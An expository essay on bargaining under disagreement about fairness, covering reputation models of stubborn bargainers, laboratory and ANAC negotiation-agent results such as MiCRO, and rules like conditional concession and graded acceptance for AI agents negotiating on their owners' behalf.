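Two players divide a surplus. Each has a small chance z of being a stubborn type that always demands a share α and accepts nothing less. Otherwise, the player is rational and dislikes delay. A rational player that revealed it was rational would have to accept the demand of an opponent that might be stubborn, so it imitates the stubborn type from the start. The players are then in a war of attrition, where each waits for the other to give in.

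Suppose α is 70%, z is 1%, and delay costs each player about 10% of its payoff per day. By accepting now, a player would get 30%, so each day of waiting costs it about 3% of the surplus. If the other side gives in, the player gets 70% instead, a gain of 40%. Waiting is just worthwhile if the other side gives in at a rate of 3/40, or 7.5%, per day. In general, for a delay cost r, the rate is

λ = r(1 − α) / (2α − 1)

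In equilibrium, each player expects the other to give in at exactly this rate, without knowing whether the other is rational or stubborn. If the rate were higher, a rational player would prefer to wait, and if it were lower, they would concede at once. Because stubborn players never give in, rational ones must give in at a rate slightly above 7.5% per day at first, and faster as time passes. Each day without a concession makes it more likely that the other player is stubborn. This probability starts at 1%, doubles about every nine days, and reaches 100% after 61 days, by which time every rational player has given in.

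The loss is far out of proportion to the number of stubborn types. A rational player averages 30%, the same as if it had conceded immediately, so more than 40% of the surplus is lost. Players never reach agreement only if both are stubborn, which happens in one meeting out of 10,000, so nearly all the loss comes from delay between bargainers who would each have accepted less.

Faster negotiation would not prevent delay. Abreu and Gul prove that the details of the procedure stop mattering once both sides can make offers often enough. Two software agents could exchange thousands of offers a second and still hold out for weeks if their owners remained just as willing to wait.

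The repeated asymmetric game gives a similar result. Suppose both sides are equally impatient, and each has the same small chance of being stubborn about its favourite action. Conceding is worth 2 a round to player 1, and it gains 2 more if player 2 gives in. For player 2, both amounts are 1. Because each player's gain equals its value of conceding, both give in at the same rate. They average 2 and 1 a round, the most that two clashing norms can earn under the bound in the previous section. This is a third less than they would get from the shared coin.

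Small differences in reputation can change the outcome greatly. If player 1's chance of being stubborn rises from 1% to 2% while player 2's stays at 1%, player 2 must give in at the start half the time. Player 1's average payoff rises from 2 to 3, while player 2's stays at 1. A builder therefore has a strong incentive to be known for making slightly more stubborn agents than its rivals do.

A bargainer also becomes stronger by asking for less, because the counterpart then has less to gain by holding out. Abreu and Gul show that this can remove the delay. If rational players can imitate many demands and the chance of true stubbornness becomes very small on both sides at the same rate, rational players choose nearly compatible demands. They then divide the surplus according to patience, so a player who discounts the future at half its counterpart's rate gets two thirds. Even with few possible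 demands, delay disappears in this limit unless the two sides are exactly balanced, as in both examples above.

These predictions depend on how stubborn types get their demands. Abreu and Gul's model assumes a fixed demand for each stubborn type. Sanktjohanser (2022), in *Optimally Stubborn*, lets stubborn players choose their demands, though they still cannot concede afterwards. When the chance of meeting a stubborn player is small, any division of payoffs and any length of delay can then occur in equilibrium. The outcome depends on which demands players associate with stubbornness, and those beliefs can support an aggressive demand as easily as a moderate one.

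### Stubborn robots in the laboratory

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model with people. Two subjects each made a claim and, if the claims were incompatible, repeatedly chose between insisting and giving in. Some versions included computer players with fixed demands. Subjects imitated these players, as the model implies, and made high claims much more often than in versions without computer players. Some subjects instead opened by claiming only a third, which the researchers attributed to a wish to avoid conflict.

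A later experiment measures more closely how much imitation such players cause and tests a remedy. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, had shown that outside options can remove the reason to imitate. If leaving is better than accepting the stubborn type's terms, nobody will accept them, so a rational player gains nothing by pretending to be stubborn and does best to reveal itself immediately. In the asymmetric game, a player 1 that could get 2.5 elsewhere would leave rather than accept S, so a strategic player 2 would have no reason to insist on it.

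Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, recruited 392 students in Norway and Denmark for 2,180 games. Two players took turns proposing how to divide a pie that shrank by 10% after each round. In half of the main versions, a quarter of a subject's opponents were robots that always demanded 70%, and the subjects knew this. Some versions also let either player leave, which gave each of them a third of the pie. These are the results among human subjects, after the researchers set aside the first three games as practice:

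| | No outside option | Outside option |
|---|---|---|
| **With robots: opened by demanding 70%** | 45% | 13% |
| **With robots: average delay in rounds** | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| **No robots: opened by demanding over two thirds** | 11% | 10% |

Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10% to 13% of the subjects were stubborn by nature, because they kept making the same demands as the robots even when they could expect opponents to leave. This implies that about a third of subjects were imitating the robots when opponents could not leave.

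One person in ten was naturally stubborn, which should have made stubbornness worth imitating even without robots, but there was no sign that anyone imitated it. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this to a lack of shared beliefs. With robots, everyone knew what a stubborn bargainer would demand, whereas people guessing at each other's stubbornness had no common demand to copy. Heggedal and colleagues also considered whether the robots gave subjects cover for greedy behaviour they would otherwise find embarrassing. Imitation barely changed when subjects learned after each game whether their opponent had been human, which counts against that explanation.

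Outside options reduced delay but did not make bargaining more efficient overall. Some people left when offered more than a third, giving up money to avoid an unequal deal. When robots were present and an outside option was available, pairs of human subjects lost 11% of the pie on average, but only 2% in games that ended in agreement. An outside option that pays both sides equally appeals to egalitarians even when accepting an offer would pay them more, so a sincere concern for fairness can offset much of the benefit of the threat to leave.

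In newer theory, leaving plays a similar role when neither side knows how good the other's alternatives are. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) studies a buyer with a private outside option and a seller that may be committed to a fixed price. When there are many possible demands and the chance of commitment approaches zero, the buyer immediately either accepts or leaves, so the standoff disappears but some negotiations still end without a deal.

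### From stubborn people to designed agents

In Ellingsen's model of an evolving population, each agent's success determines how widely its own policy spreads. In a market for AI agents, a developer chooses policies for thousands of agents at once, and some of those agents will meet one another.

A large developer may have reason to keep its agents flexible, because inflexible ones would often meet each other and earn nothing. Suppose it supplies a share m of all agents, everyone else's agents are flexible, and all agents play both roles equally often. If the developer's agents are inflexible, they average 3 against other developers' agents and 0 against each other, so their overall average is 3(1 − m). If they are flexible, they average 2.25. Inflexibility therefore earns more only if the developer's share is below one quarter. This limit disappears if its agents can recognise each other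 and be inflexible only with outsiders.

A second difference is that people can only pretend to be unable to concede, whereas a developer can build an agent that cannot. Sanktjohanser compares Abreu and Gul's stubborn type to an employee whose manager sends them to state a demand with no room to negotiate. Many AI agents could be in that position, but a developer would choose the agent's demand, just as the manager chose the employee's. Designed agents are therefore closer to Sanktjohanser's own model than to Abreu and Gul's, and Sanktjohanser's model, unlike theirs, does not predict a single division.

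Which account applies also depends on whether counterparts can inspect a policy. When policies are hidden, agents can imitate inflexible ones, which leads to delay. When policies are visible, counterparts can detect an agent that is only pretending to be inflexible, but its builder can respond by making it truly inflexible. A demander can also insist only against agents that will yield, as Alice's clause does. Ellingsen's equal split survives this because the agents that insist on half are visible too, and greedy agents gain nothing from meeting them.

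Partial visibility may be the worst case. The laboratory subjects imitated stubbornness when they all knew that some opponents would demand 70% but could not tell which ones. If one widely used model were known to insist on a particular norm, and agents could not verify which model they were facing, other developers' agents could imitate it. Publishing a norm is safer when counterparts can check which agents follow it.

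Developers can also copy each other's policies much faster than people change their habits. In Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, fast and well-informed copying made breakdowns shorter but more frequent, because a nearly uniform population could change all at once. A popular update that made agents more accommodating might cause no visible harm at first, because flexible and fair agents would keep reaching equal deals. The danger is that it would remove the agents whose refusals had kept greedy policies from succeeding.

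Flexible agents may also be at a disadvantage because recognising and following several norms takes more effort than repeating one demand. Heggedal and colleagues cite a theoretical result that stubborn types survive evolution if rational behaviour carries even a tiny penalty, provided some of the stubborn types make compatible demands. For software, that penalty may be small compared with the value of a deal, but inflexible policies would not need a large advantage to persist.

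## Conceding only to counterparts that concede

Agents that refuse greedy demands protect more flexible agents, but an agent that never concedes also breaks off talks with sincere counterparts whose norms differ from its own. A norm-adaptive agent can try to avoid both exploitation and these breakdowns through conditional concession, conceding only to counterparts that also concede. It can look for signs of willingness to concede in a counterpart's moves or policy.

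An agent that conditions on its counterpart's moves waits for a better offer before conceding, and needs no information beyond the offers. In the asymmetric game, player 1 might demand B in every round and lower that demand only after player 2 proposes something better for player 1 than S in every round.

An agent can condition on its counterpart's policy, conceding only if the counterpart is also norm-adaptive. In the version of the game where agents announce their norms before playing, player 1 would announce both norms only if player 2 did too. The strategy that protected generous players in Glass's tournament worked similarly. Two agents that can read each other's policies may be able to compromise without clashing. But visible policies also help a demander, because Alice's clause against adaptive programs relies on the same information.

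A list of norms can also mislead. S is optimal under both the smaller-payoff and inequity-averse functions, so a player 2 that lists only these two looks norm-adaptive but will always play S. Player 1 should instead check whether player 2 would ever accept terms that give it a lower payoff than its favourite.

### Four policies in the asymmetric game

Suppose the players bargain over the weight of a shared coin. If the coin selects B with probability p, they average 2 + 2p and 2 − p. Each player opens by asking for its favourite action in every round and then follows one of four policies:

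- An inflexible agent never changes its demand.
- An unconditionally flexible agent offers a fair coin after a clash, and accepts the counterpart's terms if the counterpart refuses.
- A conditionally flexible agent holds out until the counterpart lowers its demand, then accepts the counterpart's new terms. Assume for now that two such agents manage to start together and settle on a fair coin.
- A sham conceder wants its favourite three quarters of the time. It opens by asking for more than that, retreats to three quarters and stays there.

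Ignoring the rounds lost before agreement, the average payoffs are:

| | Player 2 inflexible | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 conditional | Player 2 sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 inflexible** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1.5 | 2.5, 1.75 |
| **Player 1 conditional** | 0, 0 | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1.5 | 2.5, 1.75 |
| **Player 1 sham** | 0, 0 | 3.5, 1.25 | 3.5, 1.25 | 0, 0 |

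If player 2 insists on S, it gets a payoff of 2 when player 1 is unconditionally flexible, but 0 when player 1 is flexible only toward counterparts that concede. If player 2 makes a genuine concession, it gets 1.5.

The sham conceder earns even more, at 1.75. It could earn 1.99 by conceding only from 100% to 99%, so rewarding any concession, however small, is hardly stricter than yielding to everybody.

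Player 1 can close this loophole by lowering its demand only as far as the counterpart has lowered its own. When the sham conceder moves from 100% S to 75% S, player 1 moves from 100% B to 75% B and waits. The sham conceder must now continue to the fair coin or get nothing. If both players match concessions, they settle on the fair coin, and neither could earn more by switching to any of the four policies in the table.

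A player 1 that waits for a concession fails to reach agreement with a sincere player 2 that cannot concede. If player 2 considers S fair and never plays anything else, this player 1 gets nothing, while a flexible player 1 would have received a payoff of 2.

Whether this price is worth paying depends on the mix of counterparts. Let s be the share of sincere agents that always insist on S, c the share that match concessions, and t the share of strategic agents, which know player 1's policy and choose their best reply to it. Player 1 then averages:

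| Player 1's policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always plays B | 4t |
| Unconditionally flexible | 2s + 3c + 2t |
| Matches concessions | 3c + 3t |

Matching concessions beats unconditional flexibility when t is more than twice s, and it beats always playing B when t is less than three times c. In the earlier example, where two of the ten builders were sincere egalitarians and eight were strategic, player 1 would average 2.4 by matching concessions. That is more than the 2 it gets when everyone knows it will yield, but less than the 3.2 it gets by always playing B, since strategic agents accept B from a player 1 that never yields.

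If instead one of the ten agents is a sincere egalitarian, four match concessions and five are strategic, player 1 earns an average of 2.7 by matching concessions, 2.4 with unconditional flexibility and 2 by always playing B. Matching concessions therefore becomes more attractive as more agents do it, and the first builder to adopt it may lose by doing so.

### When both sides wait

Two agents that each wait for the other to concede first will never concede. A similar problem arises when agents condition on each other's policies. If each is flexible only when the other is, their rules allow both to be flexible or both to be inflexible. Builders can solve this by having their agents assume that a counterpart with the same rule will be flexible.

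For agents that condition on their counterpart's moves, a simple solution is to concede whenever both sides have conceded equally. An agent then sometimes concedes first, but it stops after one step if the counterpart doesn't concede in return.

How much a player loses by taking that step depends on how finely the players can divide the terms. If they can choose any coin weight in steps of 10 percentage points, player 1's first concession is from 100% B to 90% B, which lowers its payoff by 0.2 a round. If player 2 accepts, it gets 1.1 instead of the 1 it would get from B, so it can gain at most 0.1 a round by waiting. If the players have no shared coin and must keep to a single action, player 1 can concede only by switching from B to S, so conceding first means giving up everything in dispute.

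### What counts as an equal concession

To match concessions, players also need a measure of how much each side has given up. In the asymmetric game, moving the coin 10 percentage points away from a player's favourite lowers player 1's average payoff by 0.2 but player 2's by only 0.1. If the players match percentage points, they meet at the fair coin, where player 1 averages 3 and player 2 averages 1.5. If they match losses in payoff, player 2 must move twice as far as player 1, so they meet when the coin selects B two thirds of the time. Player 1 then averages 3.33 and player 2 averages 1.33.

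Player 1 will prefer to match losses, and player 2 will prefer to match percentage points, so their original disagreement about fairness becomes a disagreement about how to measure concessions. Matching losses also requires a common payoff scale. If a change of unit doubled player 2's payoffs, equal losses would lead to the fair coin instead.

Each player can compare its own gains with its own losses, which avoids comparing payoffs between players. When player 2 moves the coin by 10 points, player 1 gains 0.2. Player 1 can reciprocate by giving up 0.2, which also means moving the coin 10 points. Player 2 can do the same calculation in its own units. The two meet at the fair coin without knowing each other's payoff scale.

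Conceding only to counterparts that concede works well when the players are dividing one thing, but negotiations over several issues are harder. A supplier might offer faster delivery, at great expense to itself, to a buyer that doesn't care about delivery speed. The supplier has made a real concession, but a buyer that counts only its own gains will offer nothing in return.

An agent can also count how many different offers the counterpart has made. If the counterpart has made 100 different offers, at least one must rank 100th or lower in its own ranking of possible deals, assuming no ties. The count sets a minimum on how far down that ranking the counterpart has gone, but not on how much value it has given up, since its top 100 deals might be almost equally good for it.

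### Retreating from an inflated demand

Matching concessions defeats the sham conceder only because both players open with their most extreme demands. Suppose player 1 thinks the fair coin is right and honestly opens with it, while player 2 opens by asking for S every time. If they then make equal concessions, they settle on a coin that selects B a quarter of the time, and player 1 gets 2.5 instead of 3. Agents therefore have a reason to exaggerate their opening demands, and if they do, those demands reveal little about what they think is fair.

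If Player 1 ignored the opening and considered only the counterpart's current terms, it would need a fixed minimum to judge them by, and it would refuse sincere counterparts whose norms fell below that minimum.

A better approach gives no credit for abandoning a demand that no impartial norm supports. In the game whose two efficient equilibria pay (15,10) and (1,11), player 2 might open with (1,11) and then offer (15,10) as a concession. Player 1 owes it nothing for this, because no impartial norm supported (1,11). This test is less useful in the asymmetric game, where impartial norms support both B and S. A player 2 that privately expects to settle for the fair coin can still open with S and defend it as egalitarian.

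Past behaviour may help to expose such an agent. If it opens with S in every negotiation and always settles for less, later counterparts can learn to discount its opening, but only if they know whom they are dealing with. *Analysis of Learning Agents in Automated Negotiation* reports that in the 2013 edition of one competition for negotiating programs, the programs could learn from earlier sessions but could not adapt to particular opponents, because opponents were anonymous. The 2021 and 2022 editions removed that restriction.

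### Tit-for-tat in the 2011 competition

That competition, the International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), has tested many ways of responding to concessions. Its agents bargain over offers, not fairness norms. Each has a private score for every possible deal and tries to reach a high-scoring one, without needing to work out what its counterpart considers fair. The results are therefore evidence about how to concede, but they provide little evidence about whether agents can resolve a disagreement over norms.

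*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes the eight finalists from the 18 teams that entered a 2011 negotiation competition. The finalists had three minutes for each negotiation. Nice Tit-for-Tat, which three of the researchers had entered, came closest to conditional concession. It conceded when the opponent offered it a better deal. When the opponent's offer got worse, it treated this as a mistake and waited. It estimated the opponent's preferences to find deals that suited both sides, and aimed for the deal with the highest Nash product, which gave it something like a fairness norm.

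ValueModelAgent estimated an opponent's concessions by counting its different bids. If the opponent had made 100 different bids and the hundredth was worth 0.94, on a scale where the best deal is worth 1, the agent estimated that the opponent had conceded at least 6%. In scenarios where delay reduced the value of a deal, the agent conceded only as much as it estimated the opponent had.

Gahboninho did almost the opposite. It made a few small concessions at the start to see how the opponent would react, and the more the opponent conceded, the harder it bargained. If the opponent was even more stubborn, Gahboninho conceded to avoid a breakdown. Opponents therefore did better by insisting than by conceding, which makes Gahboninho a natural test for any agent that concedes first.

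Gahboninho's team also contributed Nice or Die, a scenario that resembles the asymmetric game. It had only three possible deals. One gave both sides the same low score, and each of the other two gave one side a high score and the opposing side very little. The equal deal had the lowest total, so an egalitarian and a utilitarian would have disagreed about it.

Baarslag and colleagues found that the best strategies tried to exploit opponents that conceded steadily. Against an opponent that never conceded, some accepted almost any deal, while others held out and risked scoring zero. The most adaptive strategies were robust across different opponents but did not necessarily win the tournament, because some agents scored well by exploiting weak opponents despite doing poorly against the strongest ones or against copies of themselves.

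### MiCRO's minimal concessions

Dave de Jonge introduced a much simpler rule in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* (2022). MiCRO stands for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers", and it works as follows:

1. Before the talks, the agent ranks every possible deal from best to worst for itself.
2. On each turn, it counts how many different offers it has made, m, and how many the counterpart has made, n.
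3. If m is no greater than n, it proposes the next deal on its list. If m is greater, it repeats one of its earlier offers at random.
4. It accepts any offer at least as good for it as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose. It never proposes or accepts a deal worse than its no-deal payoff.

A MiCRO agent concedes when both sides have conceded equally often, so two MiCRO agents don't wait for each other indefinitely. It needs no estimate of the counterpart's preferences or measure of how much better one deal is than another.

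In the asymmetric game with coin weights in steps of 10 points, player 1 would first offer 100% B and player 2 would offer 0% B. They would then take turns conceding 10 points until they agreed on 50%. If player 2 kept demanding S instead, player 1 would stop at 90%.

Counting offers still has a weakness, because the result depends on which deals are on the list. Suppose the possible coins also include 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55%. Player 1 now has twice as many offers to make before it reaches the middle, while player 2 has no more than before. If player 1 starts, they settle on 60% and average 3.2 and 1.4. Neither player's preferences have changed, so a builder who can influence the list can gain by adding deals near their own favourite.

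MiCRO outperformed the strongest agents from four earlier ANAC competitions, and de Jonge concluded that the standard test scenarios might be too simple to show the value of modelling an opponent. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports that de Jonge later proved MiCRO optimal within a class called consistent strategies, under conditions that usually hold in the competition. De Jonge intended MiCRO as a benchmark for testing scenarios and other agents, not for practical use.

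MiCRO finished 9th of 19 entrants in the 2022 competition and 2nd of 15 in 2023. However, a later analysis found it was the best 2022 entrant by a game-theoretic test, because it formed the best Nash equilibrium. The ranking and the test can differ because an agent can raise its average score by exploiting weak opponents, as in 2011, but this doesn't help once everyone has copied its strategy.

### Conceding among three parties

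With three parties, an agent has to decide whose concessions to match. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered matching the most active counterpart, measured by the number of new offers it had made, the average counterpart, or the least active one. If two agents each match the most active counterpart, they can keep conceding in response to each other while a stubborn third agent does nothing. They may end up proposing a deal that is excellent for the third agent and poor for both of them. Matching the average has a similar flaw, so the researchers chose to match the least active counterpart.

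This rule caused a new kind of deadlock. Suppose one agent is a step behind, and the others are waiting for it to make a new offer. It hears an old offer that it prefers to its own next proposal, so it accepts that offer instead of making a new one. The third agent rejects the offer, and because the acceptance did not count as a new offer, the others are still waiting. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues fixed this by counting the acceptance of a new deal as a concession.

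They tested the three-party version against the ANAC winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018 in ten scenarios, trying every combination of agents and roles. The scores, out of 100, were:

| Agent | Average score | Average when it reached a deal | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.4 | 87.5 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 80.5 | 81.7 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko | 79.6 | 88.1 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 99.0% |

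MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 is small enough that it could be due to chance. The scores for particular trios are more informative about conditional concession. Each row below gives two agents, and the columns give the average score of the third:

| Other two agents | PonPoko as third | MiCRO as third | AgreeableAgent2018 as third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AgreeableAgent2018 | 91.8 | 86.1 | 81.5 |
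| Two MiCRO | 61.5 | 83.7 | 71.7 |
| One MiCRO, one PonPoko | 69.3 | 63.1 | 70.1 |
| Two PonPoko | 74.6 | 74.4 | 72.7 |

PonPoko, the toughest of the four agents, scored 91.8 with two accommodating partners but only 61.5 with two MiCROs, so MiCRO largely removed the reward for toughness. But the two MiCROs averaged only 63.1. These are the two lowest scores for any combination in the study. Failed negotiations are the most likely reason, although Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report agreement rates only for each agent overall. The four-policy table above shows the same trade-off, in which refusing to reward an insistent counterpart hurts both sides when that counterpart does not adjust.

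If all three agents use MiCRO, each averages 83.7 and none can gain by switching to another of the four strategies. If all three use PonPoko, each averages 74.6 and again none can gain by switching, but an agent that switched to MiCRO would lose only about a quarter of a point, which is less than the standard error of either strategy's overall average. A group of tough agents might therefore need little encouragement to start adopting conditional concession. The next switch would be harder, because two MiCROs and one PonPoko do worse than three PonPokos.

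### Holding out when there are rivals

A counterpart that can deal with someone else need not respond to an agent that holds out. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) tested nine negotiating programs in a simulated freight market. Shippers bargained over price with several carriers at once, and each side had six turns in each negotiation. A matching procedure then paired shippers and carriers based on the deals they had reached, so a carrier could agree on a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

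None of the nine programs used tit-for-tat or MiCRO. The simplest, called R, lowered its demands on a fixed schedule whatever the other side did, much like an unconditionally flexible agent. RV used the same schedule but could concede faster when its other negotiations looked unpromising. These are some of the results for carriers in a market with nine agents on each side. The margin is the average amount earned above the route's reference price, counting negotiations without a match as zero:

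| Carrier program | How it chose its offers | Matched | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | Learned by imitating another program | 79% | $98.50 |
| RL | Reinforcement learning without rivals | 62% | $90.40 |
| RL2 | Reinforcement learning with rivals | 92% | $28.70 |
| RV | Schedule, adjusted for other negotiations | 92% | −$21.80 |
| R | Fixed schedule | 93% | −$45.80 |

R found a match most often and earned the least, as we would expect if other agents benefit from unconditional concessions. But when R played the shipper, it came second of nine, with an average profit of $1,094 against the leader's $1,125, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its fixed schedule of concessions therefore reduced its profit in only one role.

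RL bargained well in the balanced market, but its match rate fell from 62% to 16% when there were only seven shippers for nine carriers. It had learned to negotiate with one counterpart at a time and had never lost a deal to a rival. RL2, which had trained against rivals, still found a match 92% of the time. But RL's few deals were good enough that it averaged slightly more than RL2 across all negotiations ($40.80 versus $36.40), so a high match rate is poor evidence that a policy serves its owner well.

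De Avila-Armenta and colleagues contrast these results with MiCRO's success in ANAC, because in their market the simplest carrier programs came last and those that learned from data or modelled the counterpart did best. But R concedes to every counterpart, whereas MiCRO stops conceding when its counterpart stops, so R's failure is not evidence against conditional concession.

The researchers also entered nine older open-weight language models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, in a smaller version of the market. The models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with two of the strongest programs and won none, but they were well behind the best models of late 2026.

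A MiCRO carrier would face a problem in this market that did not arise in ANAC. If a shipper repeats its offer while waiting for other carriers to lower their prices, MiCRO will stop conceding and may lose the job. The shipper may be holding firm because it sees other carriers competing, without trying to exploit anyone. An agent that responds only to moves would treat this shipper like a strategic demander, so it also needs to estimate what the counterpart could get from somebody else.

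## Accepting unfair terms only when the demander also loses

An agent that matches concessions gets nothing when it bargains with a sincere egalitarian that never concedes, although almost any deal would be better for both. Graded acceptance lets the agent get some of that value by accepting terms it considers unfair, but only in a way that leaves the demander worse off than the fair terms would have.

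### A worse deal for both sides

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposed accepting unfair terms only when the agent demanding them also loses. His example is the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which (12,12) is fair, mutual defection gives (8,8), and an agent should refuse (9,14). Yudkowsky would also refuse (11,13), even if the other agent sincerely thought it was fair and (12,12) was not. Accepting it would give the other agent 13 instead of 12 because of its belief, so other agents would have a reason to adopt the same belief.

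Yudkowsky would accept (10,11), however. The first agent gets 2 less than it considers fair, but the other gets 1 less than it would have under (12,12), so it gains nothing from its different idea of fairness. The other agent can accept for a similar reason. It thinks the first agent deserved 11, and the first agent got only 10, so the first agent gained nothing by holding out for 12. Both get more than 8, though by disagreeing they lose three of the 24 points they could have shared.

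The agents could produce these averages with a lottery that selects full cooperation 45% of the time, the (9,14) deal 20% and mutual defection 35%. Yudkowsky's numbers are only illustrative. If one agent gets 11 in this game, the other can get at most 12⅔, but the argument works for any number above 12.

To apply the rule more generally, an agent makes a descending list of outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both sides. Yudkowsky gives the example (100,100), (98,99), (96,98), where each step lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and its counterpart's by 1. The agent can end the list well above the no-deal payoffs if the terms become too lopsided, and refuse anything beyond that. The counterpart makes its own list from its own idea of fairness. Unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness, they should be able to agree on an outcome somewhere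 in between.

### Refusing at random

The asymmetric game has no outcome that is slightly worse than S for both players, but player 1 can create one by sometimes refusing. A reply to Yudkowsky's post suggested this for the case above. If the first agent accepts (11,13) 80% of the time and otherwise defects, the other agent averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, its fair payoff, and the first averages 10.4. The other agent is then indifferent between the two demands, so the first should accept slightly less than 80% of the time.

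If the demander gets F under the fair terms, D under the terms it demands and N without a deal, the agent should accept with a probability p such that

p < (F − N) / (D − N)

Suppose a fair deal is worth 10 to each side, failing to agree is worth 0 to each, and the other side offers terms that give it 15 and the agent 4. The agent should accept with a probability just under 2/3. The demander then averages slightly less than the 10 it would get from a fair deal, and the agent averages about 2.7, compared with the 4 it would get by always accepting.

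Now suppose player 1 considers B fair and player 2 announces that it will play only S. Player 2 would get 1 from B and 2 from S, so player 1 should accept S with a probability just under 1/2. Each player then averages just under 1. If player 1 always accepted S, each would get 2, so the refusals reduce each player's average payoff by slightly more than 1.

A norm-adaptive player 1 can treat all the norms in its set this way, accepting each one less often the more it favours player 2. This version makes larger demands slightly less profitable than smaller ones:

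| Player 2 insists on | Player 1 accepts | Player 1 averages | Player 2 averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100% | 4 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 65% | 1.95 | 0.975 |
| S | 47.5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In a repeated game, player 1 doesn't need to randomise. Over twenty rounds, it can play S in nine and B in eleven, so a player 2 that always plays S earns 18 instead of the 20 it would get from B. The eleven-round holdout in the earlier discussion of sincere and strategic demanders is therefore a form of graded acceptance.

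With graded acceptance, player 1 averages 3.4 against the ten builders in that discussion, two of whom are sincere egalitarians and eight strategic. It gets about 1 from each egalitarian and 4 from each strategic agent, because strategic agents no longer gain by insisting on S. Always playing B would average 3.2, matching concessions 2.4, and yielding to everyone 2. Graded acceptance beats yielding to everyone if more than a third of counterparts end up accepting B.

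The more a breakdown hurts the demander, the less often the other side needs to refuse. In the game of Chicken described earlier, a driver loses 10 in a crash and 1 by swerving alone. Suppose this holds for both drivers, and the fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who swerves, so that each loses 0.5 on average. If the other driver refuses to swerve, Alice can remove the advantage of refusing by swerving just under 95% of the time. She then averages about −1.45, compared with −1 if she always swerves and −10 if she never does. But she still crashes about one time in twenty, which may be too often if the crash stands for a war.

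### Giving each side what the other thinks it is due

Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule in the replies to Yudkowsky's post. Each side names the outcome it considers fair, and each then receives the payoff it would get under the other side's outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, the first agent thinks the other deserves 12, and the other thinks the first deserves 11, so they get (11,12), which is better for both than (10,11).

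In the asymmetric game, player 2 thinks player 1 deserves 2, and player 1 thinks player 2 deserves 1. They therefore get (2,1), which equals the earlier limit on what players with clashing norms can earn, and they can reach it with the same three-way lottery between B, S and breakdown. Armstrong argued that the rule is hard to exploit because a player's claim determines only the other's payoff. The rule is also the best the players can do if neither may receive more than the other considers fair.

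The weakness is that a player has no reason to prefer one claim over another. Player 2 gets 1 whether it names B, S or a random mix of the two, but its choice moves player 1's payoff between 4 and 2. One commenter imagined agents called "pirates", which choose whatever is worst for the other side when their own payoffs are equal. A pirate playing as player 2 would always name S. Even without pirates, a small error or a slight dislike of the other player could decide the result.

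Yudkowsky's descending list avoids this by making the demander lose something. We can treat Armstrong's rule as a special case in which the penalty is zero. Suppose instead that for every point a player falls short of its own fair payoff, it requires the other to fall short by a fixed fraction of a point. If player 1 considers B fair and player 2 considers S fair, the best deal that satisfies both is:

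| Penalty per point | Player 1 averages | Player 2 averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.88 | 0.79 |

If everyone calculates perfectly, a tiny penalty is enough to discipline a pirate and wastes almost nothing. But it gives other players only a weak reason to moderate their claims. With a penalty of 0.1, naming the fair coin instead of B would raise player 1's average only from 1.88 to 1.94, while raising player 2's from 0.79 to 1.39. A larger penalty makes moderation more rewarding but wastes more when both players are sincere.

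Another commenter pointed out that under Armstrong's rule a player could use its claim as a threat. Player 2 could say that it will name S unless player 1 agrees to name the fair coin, and it would lose nothing by carrying out the threat. Armstrong accepted this but replied that every system has the same problem. Even if a random draw let one player dictate the outcome, each could still threaten to be a harsher dictator.

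The players could also give the wasted value to somebody else. One reply proposed adding a third agent, Charlie, who receives whatever is left after the other two have been paid what each thinks the other deserves. If the payoffs in the asymmetric game were dollars that the players could hand over, they would choose B, worth $5 in total. Player 1 would keep $2, player 2 would get $1 and Charlie would get $2. Charlie would then benefit from their disagreement, and might bribe one of them to make a more extreme claim. The proposed remedies were to pay the disputing agents slightly less or to involve so many agents that bribery becomes impractical. Neither helps if everyone has to be part of the same deal, because no outsider is left to receive the surplus.

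### Nonexploited bargaining

*Cooperative Oracles*, a post subtitled "Nonexploited Bargaining", generalises Yudkowsky's idea to any number of players. Each player has a fair set, the set of all outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. The word "fair" is loose, because the set may include outcomes in which the player exploits others. The procedure selects an outcome that is efficient among those in every player's fair set.

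This would fail if the fair sets had no outcome in common, so the post restricts what a fair set can be. Whatever the other players do, a player must always have some response that leaves it unexploited. Its acceptable responses must also form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable responses is acceptable too, and they must satisfy a continuity condition. In symbols, let r be an outcome, consisting of one randomised action rᵢ for each player i. Each player has a function fᵢ that gives its acceptable responses to r, with non-empty convex values and a closed graph, and its fair set is

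Fᵢ = {r : rᵢ ∈ fᵢ(r)}

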